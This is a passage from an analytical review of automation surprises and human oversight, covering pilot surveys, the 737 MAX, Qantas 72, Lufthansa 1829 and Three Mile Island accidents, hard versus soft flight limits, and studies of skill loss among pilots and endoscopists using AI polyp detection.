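The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one every 110 flights. Pilots get a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) only about once every eight years, so automation surprises are roughly 25 times as common. Most of a pilot's experience of surprising automation must come from systems that simply fly the route.

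The FAA and the airline industry set up the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group to study how crews use automation. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports from US pilots and controllers. The automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way in about 46% of the accidents, 60% of the major incidents and 38% of the incident reports. Pilots selected the wrong mode, or failed to select one, in 27% of the accidents.

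Comparing the 46% of accidents with the one flight in 110 doesn't show how much a surprise raises the risk of an accident. The working group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path, where problems with automation are easiest to find, and it warns that its percentages don't show how often anything happens in normal flying. Investigators also spend months reconstructing what the automation did, which nobody does after an uneventful flight. In some of these accidents, a failure elsewhere in the aircraft may have caused both the surprise and the crash.

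Surveys have different problems. Pilots can't report a mode change they never noticed, and they forget minor surprises, so the true rate could be higher than three a year. But pilots who remember a striking event may be more likely to volunteer, which would raise the estimate. Asking pilots about the last event they remember probably also makes surprises look more serious than they usually are. The incident reports have the same problems, since pilots decide which events to report and describe them from memory.

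Trained observers can avoid some of this by sitting in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group combined results from 9,155 observed flights and studied a sample of the observers' written accounts in more detail. In that sample, observers rated the crew's management of automation as poor or marginal on about 10% of flights during take-off and climb, and on about 12% during descent and landing. Pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings in those phases. These rates are based on a known number of flights, but an observer can see a wrong selection much more easily than a pilot's surprise.

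The observers' accounts also showed that calling out and cross-checking each mode did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. Crews avoided it by working out beforehand what a mode would make the aircraft do.

Woods and Sarter offer two reasons why so many surprises lead to so few accidents. Pilots usually know enough to catch the problem and recover. A surprise also tends to become dangerous only when it coincides with something else, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or a late change of plan. The first reason will continue to apply only if pilots keep those skills.

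### Two explanations and a weak test

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of why surprises happen. One is Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, in which people trust a reliable machine, check it less and so lose track of what it is doing. The other is Rankin, Woltjer and Field's 2016 account of sensemaking, in which a crew continuously fit what they observe to what they expect, and change their interpretation when the mismatch becomes too large. In this second account, surprises arise from the whole system of crew, machine and circumstances, including automation that is hard to understand.

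De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each explanation and compared them with the pilots' answers:

| | Complacency predicts | Sensemaking predicts | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did trust fall?** | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% said it hadn't changed, and 9% reported a large fall |
| **Who noticed the problem?** | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% had an alert and 5% heard from the other pilot |
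| **What caused it?** | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction |

They conclude that the answers were a "good fit" with sensemaking on all three points, but this means only that the answers tended in the direction they expected. Their statistical tests for the first two questions show that pilots didn't choose the available options equally often, which almost any explanation would predict.

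Unchanged trust after a surprise is weak evidence against complacency, because a pilot who was surprised because they had pressed the wrong button has no reason to trust the automation less. Even so, about 41% of the pilots said their trust had fallen at least slightly.

The question about who noticed the problem was biased toward the pilot answering it. De Boer and Hurts had asked pilots about the last time they exclaimed "What is it doing now?", and someone who exclaims that has usually just noticed something. Pilots were less likely to recall surprises that the other pilot caught and corrected quietly. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember having solved the problem themselves.

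The third comparison is the weakest. Most pilots blamed a malfunction, which neither explanation had predicted. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as a lack of understanding, because systems as reliable as an aircraft's should rarely malfunction. But malfunctions can be rare among all flights and still be common among surprises, since they tend to surprise people. Their interpretation may still be right in many cases, since Woods and Sarter heard designers respond to similar problems by saying that the system had "performed as designed". To settle the question, someone would have to compare the pilots' accounts with technical records.

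De Boer and Dekker's percentages for the other causes also need adjusting. They report that pilots blamed a lack of knowledge in 19% of cases and too much trust in 12%, but the 19% appears to be a share of the 180 events, while the 12% is a share of all 315 causes that pilots named. As a share of events, too much trust rises to 21%, slightly more than lack of knowledge. When asked about surprises in general, however, pilots rated lack of knowledge as a somewhat more frequent cause (3.1 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.9 for too much trust).

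Dekker was also a longstanding critic of the idea of complacency, so he was not a neutral judge of the two accounts. The survey gives some reason to doubt that over-trust causes most surprises, but it doesn't establish that the sensemaking account is correct. The two accounts are also compatible, since divided attention can explain why a pilot misses a mode change, and sensemaking can explain why the pilot then misunderstands the situation for so long.

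### Whether surprise makes people yield or resist

Pilots often leave surprising automation in control. They were reluctant to take over in three of the 26 accidents (about 12%) that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed. The group defined this as continuing to use automation even when it malfunctioned or did something the crew didn't expect, sometimes while spending time reprogramming it. On ordinary flights, letting the automation carry on in its own way seemed to be the accepted response when controllers changed an aircraft's route or altitude.

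Accident files probably exaggerate this tendency, because crews who disconnect the autopilot in time avoid an accident. The automation in these cases was also flying the route, not stopping the crew from doing something dangerous. Accidents in which crews fought a safety system, such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, show that surprised pilots sometimes resist for as long as they can.

No study described here measured how surprise affects whether people yield to an override or resist it, so what follows is inference. Surprise delays a person's considered response, and during that delay they usually yield to automatic braking but fail to follow a resolution advisory (RA).

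The delay from startle alone is probably small. It was 0.2 seconds in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and a pilot has five seconds to respond to an RA, so it can't explain many late responses. A car at 65 mph travels about six metres in 0.2 seconds. Working out what is happening could take much longer, but the clicking task didn't measure that.

Surprise can also affect whether people yield to an override, if they treat it as evidence that the machine is wrong. It is usually weak evidence, because justified overrides are surprising too. A driver who has seen the danger will normally brake before the car has to, so justified interventions happen mostly when the driver has missed something. If half of all interventions are justified, and 90% of the justified ones and 99% of the false ones surprise the driver, a surprised driver should lower their estimate of the probability of real danger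 only from 50% to about 48%. If failing to brake for a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as braking for nothing, the driver should still yield. A clear view of an empty road would be much stronger evidence that the machine is wrong.

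## Accidents in which crews fought a safety system

In several well-known accidents, crews had good reason to fight a safety system because false sensor readings were causing it to steer the aircraft towards danger. Recovery depended mostly on whether the system stopped or the crew could stop it. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX kept pushing the nose down after pilots corrected it, and two crews lost control. Two Airbus crews had a similar problem and landed safely. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, operators easily overrode an emergency cooling system that was responding correctly, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

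The aircraft cases all involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Small vanes near the aircraft's nose measure the angle, and software lowers the nose when the readings are too high.

| | Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | Qantas 72 (2008) | Lufthansa 1829 (2014) | Three Mile Island (1979) |
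|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system's data indicated** | Angle of attack too high | Angle of attack too high | Angle of attack too high | Pressure too low in the cooling circuit |
| **What was true** | Angle was normal | Angle was normal | Angle was normal | The circuit was leaking |
| **What the crew could see** | A stall warning, conflicting airspeeds and a moving trim wheel | Conflicting warnings and one unreliable display | A warning band rising on the speed scale | Falling pressure, but a rising water level |
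| **What could restore control or cooling** | Trimming the nose up, then cutting power to the trim motor | Pulling back once the command ended | Holding the stick back, then switching off a data unit | Leaving the pumps on and closing a backup valve |
| **Time available** | About 13 minutes from take-off on the first flight, under 4 from the first activation on the second | About 2 seconds in the first dive | About 90 seconds to level off, then 55 minutes to find the right switch | Over an hour before serious damage |

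### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, these engines tend to push the nose up, which made the control column feel lighter than the certification rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's angle sets the trim, which determines the pitch the aircraft settles at when nobody touches the controls. Pulling the column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabiliser, and a badly set stabiliser can overpower them. The original software worked like this:

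1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds.
3. The pilots could interrupt this and trim the nose back up with switches on the control column, but the switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did.
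4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

Two full MCAS activations without a correction could move the stabiliser close to its limit. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped automatic nose-down trim, but on the 737 MAX it didn't stop MCAS.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before. Keneally (2019) reports in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* that the sensor had an undetected error of 21 degrees. The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times and kept the aircraft roughly level. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose-down trim built up. The aircraft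 hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a note from Australia's transport safety agency, the ATSB.

Indonesia's official report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), also analyses the aircraft's previous flight, on which another crew had the same problem. With an off-duty pilot helping in the cockpit, they switched off power to the stabiliser motor, trimmed by hand and flew on to Jakarta. So a crew could stop MCAS without knowing what it was. But *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* explains that their written account of the fault was incomplete and that mechanics didn't fix it.

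Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, in line with US guidance. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that Boeing hadn't examined the effect of repeated false activations. A three-second response to one activation isn't a good measure of whether a crew can cope with more than 20 while a stall warning shakes the control column and the airspeed displays disagree.

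### Why cutting off the electric trim wasn't enough

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told crews to respond to a false activation by trimming with the column switches and then cutting off the electric trim. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut off the electric trim but still lost control.

Shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The pilots trimmed part of the way back, and MCAS activated again. About 40 seconds after the first activation began, they cut power to the stabiliser motor. This stopped the next MCAS command from moving the stabiliser, which was still set well nose-down.

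The same cut-out disabled the pilots' own trim switches, so they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel connected to it by cable. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Air loads rise with the square of speed, so at 340 knots they are about 85% greater than at 250. Pulling the column back to keep the nose up also increased the load on the stabiliser. The first officer tried the wheel and said it wasn't working.

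About two and a half minutes after the cut-out, the crew apparently turned the electric trim back on. They trimmed the nose up twice, very briefly, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The aircraft dived into the ground less than four minutes after MCAS first activated, killing all 157 people on board.

The US and French accident investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report covered too little of the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce power. Lower speed would have made the trim wheel easier to turn, but the crew had to realize this while handling a stall warning, which pilots normally answer by gaining speed, and a control problem that already took both pilots' strength. They had found the correct switch quickly, but the procedure would have worked much better if they had first trimmed all the way back, a step that a crew under this much pressure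 could easily cut short.

### What the redesign changed

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column. Boeing also fixed the alert for sensor disagreement, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

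The limit on MCAS's strength may matter more than the second sensor. With only two readings, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it disables MCAS and the protection it provides. If both sensors were wrong by similar amounts, the comparison wouldn't detect the error, but the pilots should still be able to overpower MCAS because it can't keep adding nose-down trim.

### Qantas 72: a dive that ended by itself

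An Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own data unit. On 7 October 2008, a fault in one unit was enough to make Qantas flight 72, an A330, dive (ATSB, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008*, 2011).

The flight control computers normally used the average of the first two readings and checked them against all three. If one of those two readings suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that data unit. But after the 1.2 seconds, the software accepted the next value without checking it, so a short false reading followed by another exactly 1.2 seconds later could get through.

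The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Its real angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but the faulty unit sent 50.6, which gave an average of about 26. Two protections against high angles then moved the elevators a combined 10 degrees nose-down. If the false reading had been high enough to push the average above 30 degrees, the aircraft would have switched to a backup mode without one of these protections, and the dive would have been gentler.

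For two minutes before the nose dropped, the crew had been getting contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. The captain no longer trusted his own display and was flying by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. When the nose dropped, he immediately pulled back on his stick, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft then responded normally. It had reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet before he began climbing back to his assigned altitude.

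The first dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and the dive threw many of them into the ceiling.

A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. After that, the computers had recorded enough faults to switch the aircraft to the backup mode. The crew landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive, without identifying the cause or stopping the false data. They recovered from both dives because each command was brief and the captain was ready to fly when it ended.

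The ATSB considers it very unlikely that the software flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. The stronger of the two protections was unavailable during approach. Below 500 feet, the other waited two seconds before acting, so these brief false readings could not trigger it. MCAS had no such safeguard and activated shortly after take-off, as soon as the pilots raised the flaps.

### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors against one

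On 5 November 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at almost the same angle, about 4.5 degrees, while the aircraft was climbing out of Bilbao. It flew normally for several more minutes because that angle is safe at low speed. But the software's limit on the angle falls as the aircraft gets faster, and it eventually dropped below the frozen reading.

According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet. The protection activated at once and lowered the nose. He pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent near 27,000 feet.

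Meanwhile, the computers compared the three sensors and rejected the one that differed from the other two. It was the only one working.

The captain now had to hold the stick more than halfway back to fly level. He and the co-pilot confirmed that their airspeed readings were correct by comparing pitch and engine power with figures in a handbook, but the handbook had no procedure for this problem. They messaged the airline's technicians, who first suggested switching off the third data unit if necessary. That unit was the one giving correct data, and switching it off changed nothing.

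The technicians then realised from the values the aircraft had sent that the first two sensors might have frozen. On their advice, the crew switched off the second data unit, 55 minutes after the descent had begun. This put the aircraft into its backup mode, which ended the protection and returned the stick to normal. All 109 people on board landed safely.

The crew were fortunate that pulling back was enough. A month later, Airbus warned operators that in such cases even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. It issued a new emergency procedure in which crews switch off two of the three data units, and the European regulator made this mandatory the next day. Crews could then act in seconds, without working out which sensors had frozen or waiting for advice from the ground.

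The US Department of Transportation had already published a rule addressing this danger after every angle-of-attack sensor on an Airbus became blocked during a climb. The rule did not attribute the safety system's activation to pilot error, and it required an emergency procedure for blocked sensors.

### Should a pilot be able to push through the limit?

Airbus uses hard limits, which pilots can't exceed while the system is in its normal mode. The Boeing 777 and 787 use soft limits. Their controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pulls or turns hard enough can go beyond it.

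Hard limits, which pilots cannot override, let a pilot react violently without having to be precise. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the stick fully back, and the software will keep the wing just short of a stall. With a soft limit, which pilots can override, they would have to judge how far to pull while badly startled. Hard limits also protect pilots who have misunderstood the situation. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much near Buffalo, New York, and a safety device pushed the control column forward to lower the nose. The captain overpowered it, and the crash killed 50 people. The aircraft had already stalled, so letting the device lower the nose might not have saved it, but pulling back made recovery much less likely.

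Supporters of soft limits argue that designers can't foresee every emergency and that bad data can trigger a limit for no reason. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with a pull-up of about five times the force of gravity. A typical hard limit would have allowed only half that. But a modern Airbus's other protections might have prevented the dive.

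A soft limit would have made little difference on Qantas 72, because the dive injured people within about two seconds and a pilot needs part of that time to react. Lufthansa 1829 is a much better argument for a soft limit, because its crew had time, outside evidence and a correct airspeed, but no direct way to override the software.

Being able to override a system isn't enough if the override doesn't last. Pilots could physically counter MCAS all along, but each correction lasted only a few seconds. A soft limit is useful only if it stays overridden. The best design for aircraft is probably a hard limit with one quick, well-known way to switch it off, because crews would rarely exceed it by reflex but could still escape it when they had evidence that it was wrong. But Three Mile Island shows the risk of making a safety system easy to switch off.

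### The cooling system that was right

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fuel still needed cooling because it keeps producing heat after a shutdown.

The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Its going out meant only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped.

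After about two minutes, the falling pressure started the emergency pumps, which forced in roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the circuit at the right pressure. Normally a high level there means the circuit has plenty of water. This time, steam was forming in the circuit and pushing water into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

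The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Less than three minutes after the pumps started, they shut one down and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. They did not stop the leak until 6:22 a.m., when they closed a backup valve.

The operators were following the wrong instrument, the pressuriser's water level gauge. Low pressure together with a high water level should have suggested a leak at the top of the pressuriser, but no gauge showed how much water covered the fuel. The hot pipe beyond the relief valve was another clue, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to high temperature readings there.

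The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also found that the same type of valve had stuck at an Ohio reactor 18 months earlier, and that operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged the company to send clearer instructions, but the instructions had not reached Three Mile Island.

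About a week after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants with reactors of this design not to override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would be unsafe. Operators had to leave the emergency pumps running until one of two conditions was met:

- The separate low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes.
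- The emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes, and the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If the temperature margin later disappeared, the operators had to turn the pumps back on. This is a good example of a rule to yield to a safety system with a specific exception. The exception depends on a temperature test rather than on whether the operators think there is enough water. The test checks whether the water is close to boiling, which the pressuriser level had failed to show. Letting operators stop the pumps also matters, because too much cold water at high pressure can damage a reactor vessel.

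### "Wrong, strong, and silent"

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, argue that accidents like those of the 737 MAX come from a general weakness in automation. A machine acts correctly according to its data but can't detect when the data no longer match the real world. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about such "literal-minded" machines in 1950. The danger is greatest when the machine is strong (it has the authority to impose its action) and silent (people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next). They add that such machines are often hard to redirect. They want designers to treat this combination as a major hazard in every risk analysis, instead of fixing each case separately. Woods (2025) extended the warning to AI agents.

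MCAS fits the description very well. It acted in error, it could overpower the crew by activating repeatedly, and nothing in the cockpit identified it. The trim wheels did turn visibly beside the pilots' knees, and this was enough for the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight.

Qantas 72 fits the description of strong, silent automation less neatly. The software was wrong and, for two seconds, as strong as it could be, but alarms sounded constantly in the cockpit. Dekker and Woods could reply that useless warnings leave a crew as uninformed as silence does. That is reasonable, but a definition of "silent" that includes constant alarms will fit nearly any accident in which the crew were confused. The distinction also affects the remedy, because more messages would have made the Qantas crew's job harder.

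Three Mile Island is the hardest case for Dekker and Woods's argument. The emergency pumps were working correctly, and the operators could redirect them far too easily. Better information would have helped, as they would expect, but easier control would not. Any switch that helps a crew stop a system that is doing the wrong thing also helps them stop one that is working correctly, so improving control without improving information could make matters worse.

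### Would better sensors have been enough?

An obvious reply to Dekker and Woods is that Boeing simply made a basic design mistake. If MCAS had compared its two sensors from the start, neither MAX would have crashed the way it did. Dekker and Woods report that a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, and that the company dismissed the concern.

Comparing several sensors would have helped on the MAX, but the Airbus cases show that this isn't always enough. Qantas 72 had three sensors and only one faulty data unit, yet the software still let the false readings through. On Lufthansa 1829, the computers compared three sensors and rejected the correct one.

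Extra sensors help most when they fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three sensors fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, two sensors will fail together on about 3 flights in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures also affect a second sensor, for example because the same ice blocks both, two will fail together on about 3 flights in 10 million, a thousand times as often.

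Frozen sensors can also disable a protection that the crew are relying on rather than fighting. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, two sensors froze on an Airbus A320 during a test flight near Perpignan, France, in November 2008, after water had entered them during rinsing three days earlier. The crew deliberately slowed down to check that the software would prevent a stall. It didn't, and all seven people on board died.

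Most of the fixes were ordinary engineering. Airbus rewrote the software that had failed on Qantas 72, and the US Department of Transportation later required airlines to inspect or replace certain sensors after two became blocked on an A321. Dekker and Woods say the costs of their broader approach don't outweigh the risks, but they support this with examples of disasters rather than a comparison between projects that used it and projects that didn't.

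### The overrides that worked

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often a safety system is right, because a system that prevents an accident usually leaves nothing to investigate. One of the few exceptions occurred in July 2012, when an Air France A321 approaching Paris lost speed without the crew noticing, and its protection against high angles of attack activated. The flight ended without damage, according to *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the BEA, the French accident investigators.

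The same kind of protection was active in January 2009, when a US Airways A320 lost both engines and landed successfully on the Hudson River. American investigators found that it let the captain pull the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. Another part of the software kept the nose slightly lower than he wanted just before the aircraft touched the water.

The ATSB provides one of the few rates for false interventions. The flaw that affected Qantas 72 had caused false dives on only one flight in more than 28 million flight hours. If the protection prevented a stall once every million hours (an invented figure), there would be about 28 justified interventions for each false one of this kind, and a pilot would be right to yield about 97% of the time. The true share could be lower, because frozen sensors and other faults also cause false interventions, and harmless false interventions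 may go unreported.

MCAS was probably very different. Airliners rarely reach a dangerously high angle of attack with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so the original software would seldom have needed to activate. On all three flights described here, it activated because of a bad sensor. A pilot who felt it push the nose down should therefore nearly always have resisted, but only Boeing could have known that before the first crash.

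## How automation weakens the people meant to check it

People who leave most of a job to a machine get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. The evidence is strongest for thinking skills, such as working out which instrument is wrong, and operators need those skills to tell a mistaken override from a justified one. Automation that works continuously probably causes most of the loss of skill. An automatic emergency brake that acts once in several years still leaves the driver to do nearly all the driving, although its presence may encourage some drivers to take more risks.

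### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the argument mainly about industrial plants. Designers who see the operator as unreliable try to automate the job, but they don't know how to automate all of it. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens.

Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. If the process then swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged an adjustment.

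Taking over also requires knowing how the process behaves and what it is doing now. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds can't do that. She also reports a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, which later operators wouldn't have.

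The most serious irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that a company may install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, then expect a human to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept. She calls this "an impossible task".

Checking an override isn't always impossible, because people don't always have to repeat the machine's calculation. A pilot can't calculate in five seconds whether climbing or descending will leave more room, but the Lufthansa crew whose aircraft kept lowering its nose confirmed their airspeed from pitch and engine power. A check like this can reveal a mistake even when the machine is usually more reliable than the person checking it. However, it depends on knowing what the readings ought to be, and automation gives people less practice at that.

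Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Her argument counts against a design that is safe only if a person can correct the automatic response within those few seconds.

### What airline pilots forget

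In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a computer showing them how to steer, and then by hand without that guidance.

The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two said they practised without any of these aids at least sometimes. The main exception was the climb away from an abandoned landing, when pilots in one of the manual conditions strayed from 38% of their assigned speeds.

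The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight management computer. Only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

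Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings that would normally have alerted the pilots:

| Share of pilots who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeed displays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Said something was wrong** | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| **Checked other instruments** | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| **Identified the problem** | 81% | 56% | 94% |
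| **Left their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall** | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many were slow to identify the problem or to stop following the bad instrument. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

If these results are typical, pilots should be able to fly a resolution advisory (RA) by hand but may struggle to diagnose a false intervention, which is closer to what the Qantas and 737 MAX crews faced.

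The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. Some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual failures. The simulator was also harder than a real cockpit in one respect, because the co-pilot, who worked for the experimenters, would do routine tasks on request but not point out problems or suggest solutions. But an older study supports the general pattern. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found that people who had learned to fly on instruments kept their control skills after four months without flying, but their thinking skills, including memory for procedures, declined significantly.

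### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives before-and-after figures, which Casner's study lacks. It covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

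In the three months before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. With age and sex adjusted for, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

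Doctors knew when the AI was off, but the study did not randomly assign them to use it or not over the whole period. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a general trend over time, a change in the kinds of patients or the season could explain some of the decline. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

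A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
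|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were neither clearly better nor clearly worse once it was gone.

This weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't refute the Polish result. The estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Their AI didn't clearly help them while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a doctor who has become less attentive might be most likely to miss.

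Some findings are more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but they studied only six doctors. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results reassuring. An aid that points at something the user can then inspect may teach skills as well as replace them. An override offers less to learn from, especially if it lasts only a second and comes without an explanation.

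### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and got only slightly worse after that.

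Mackworth's observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals, so effective watching isn't quite impossible. But they had about 12 signals to find every half-hour, while an automated system may run for years without a serious failure.

People miss a larger share of signals when they are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People are partly right to want stronger evidence of a rarer danger, but someone who has seen nothing for months may forget how much harm a miss would do.

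Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge explains that an automatic controller may keep correcting for the fault, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate. The person then has to take over without warning, when the problem is worse than it would have been earlier.

Casner and colleagues measured how often pilots' minds wandered by asking them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, about 12% when following the computer's guidance by hand, and 7% without either. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed displays failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that inattention may have eroded these pilots' skills, but some pilots may be less attentive in everything they do.

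### More help, worse failures

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to see whether people perform worse when automation fails if it had been doing more of the work. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work at any stage or took over later stages.

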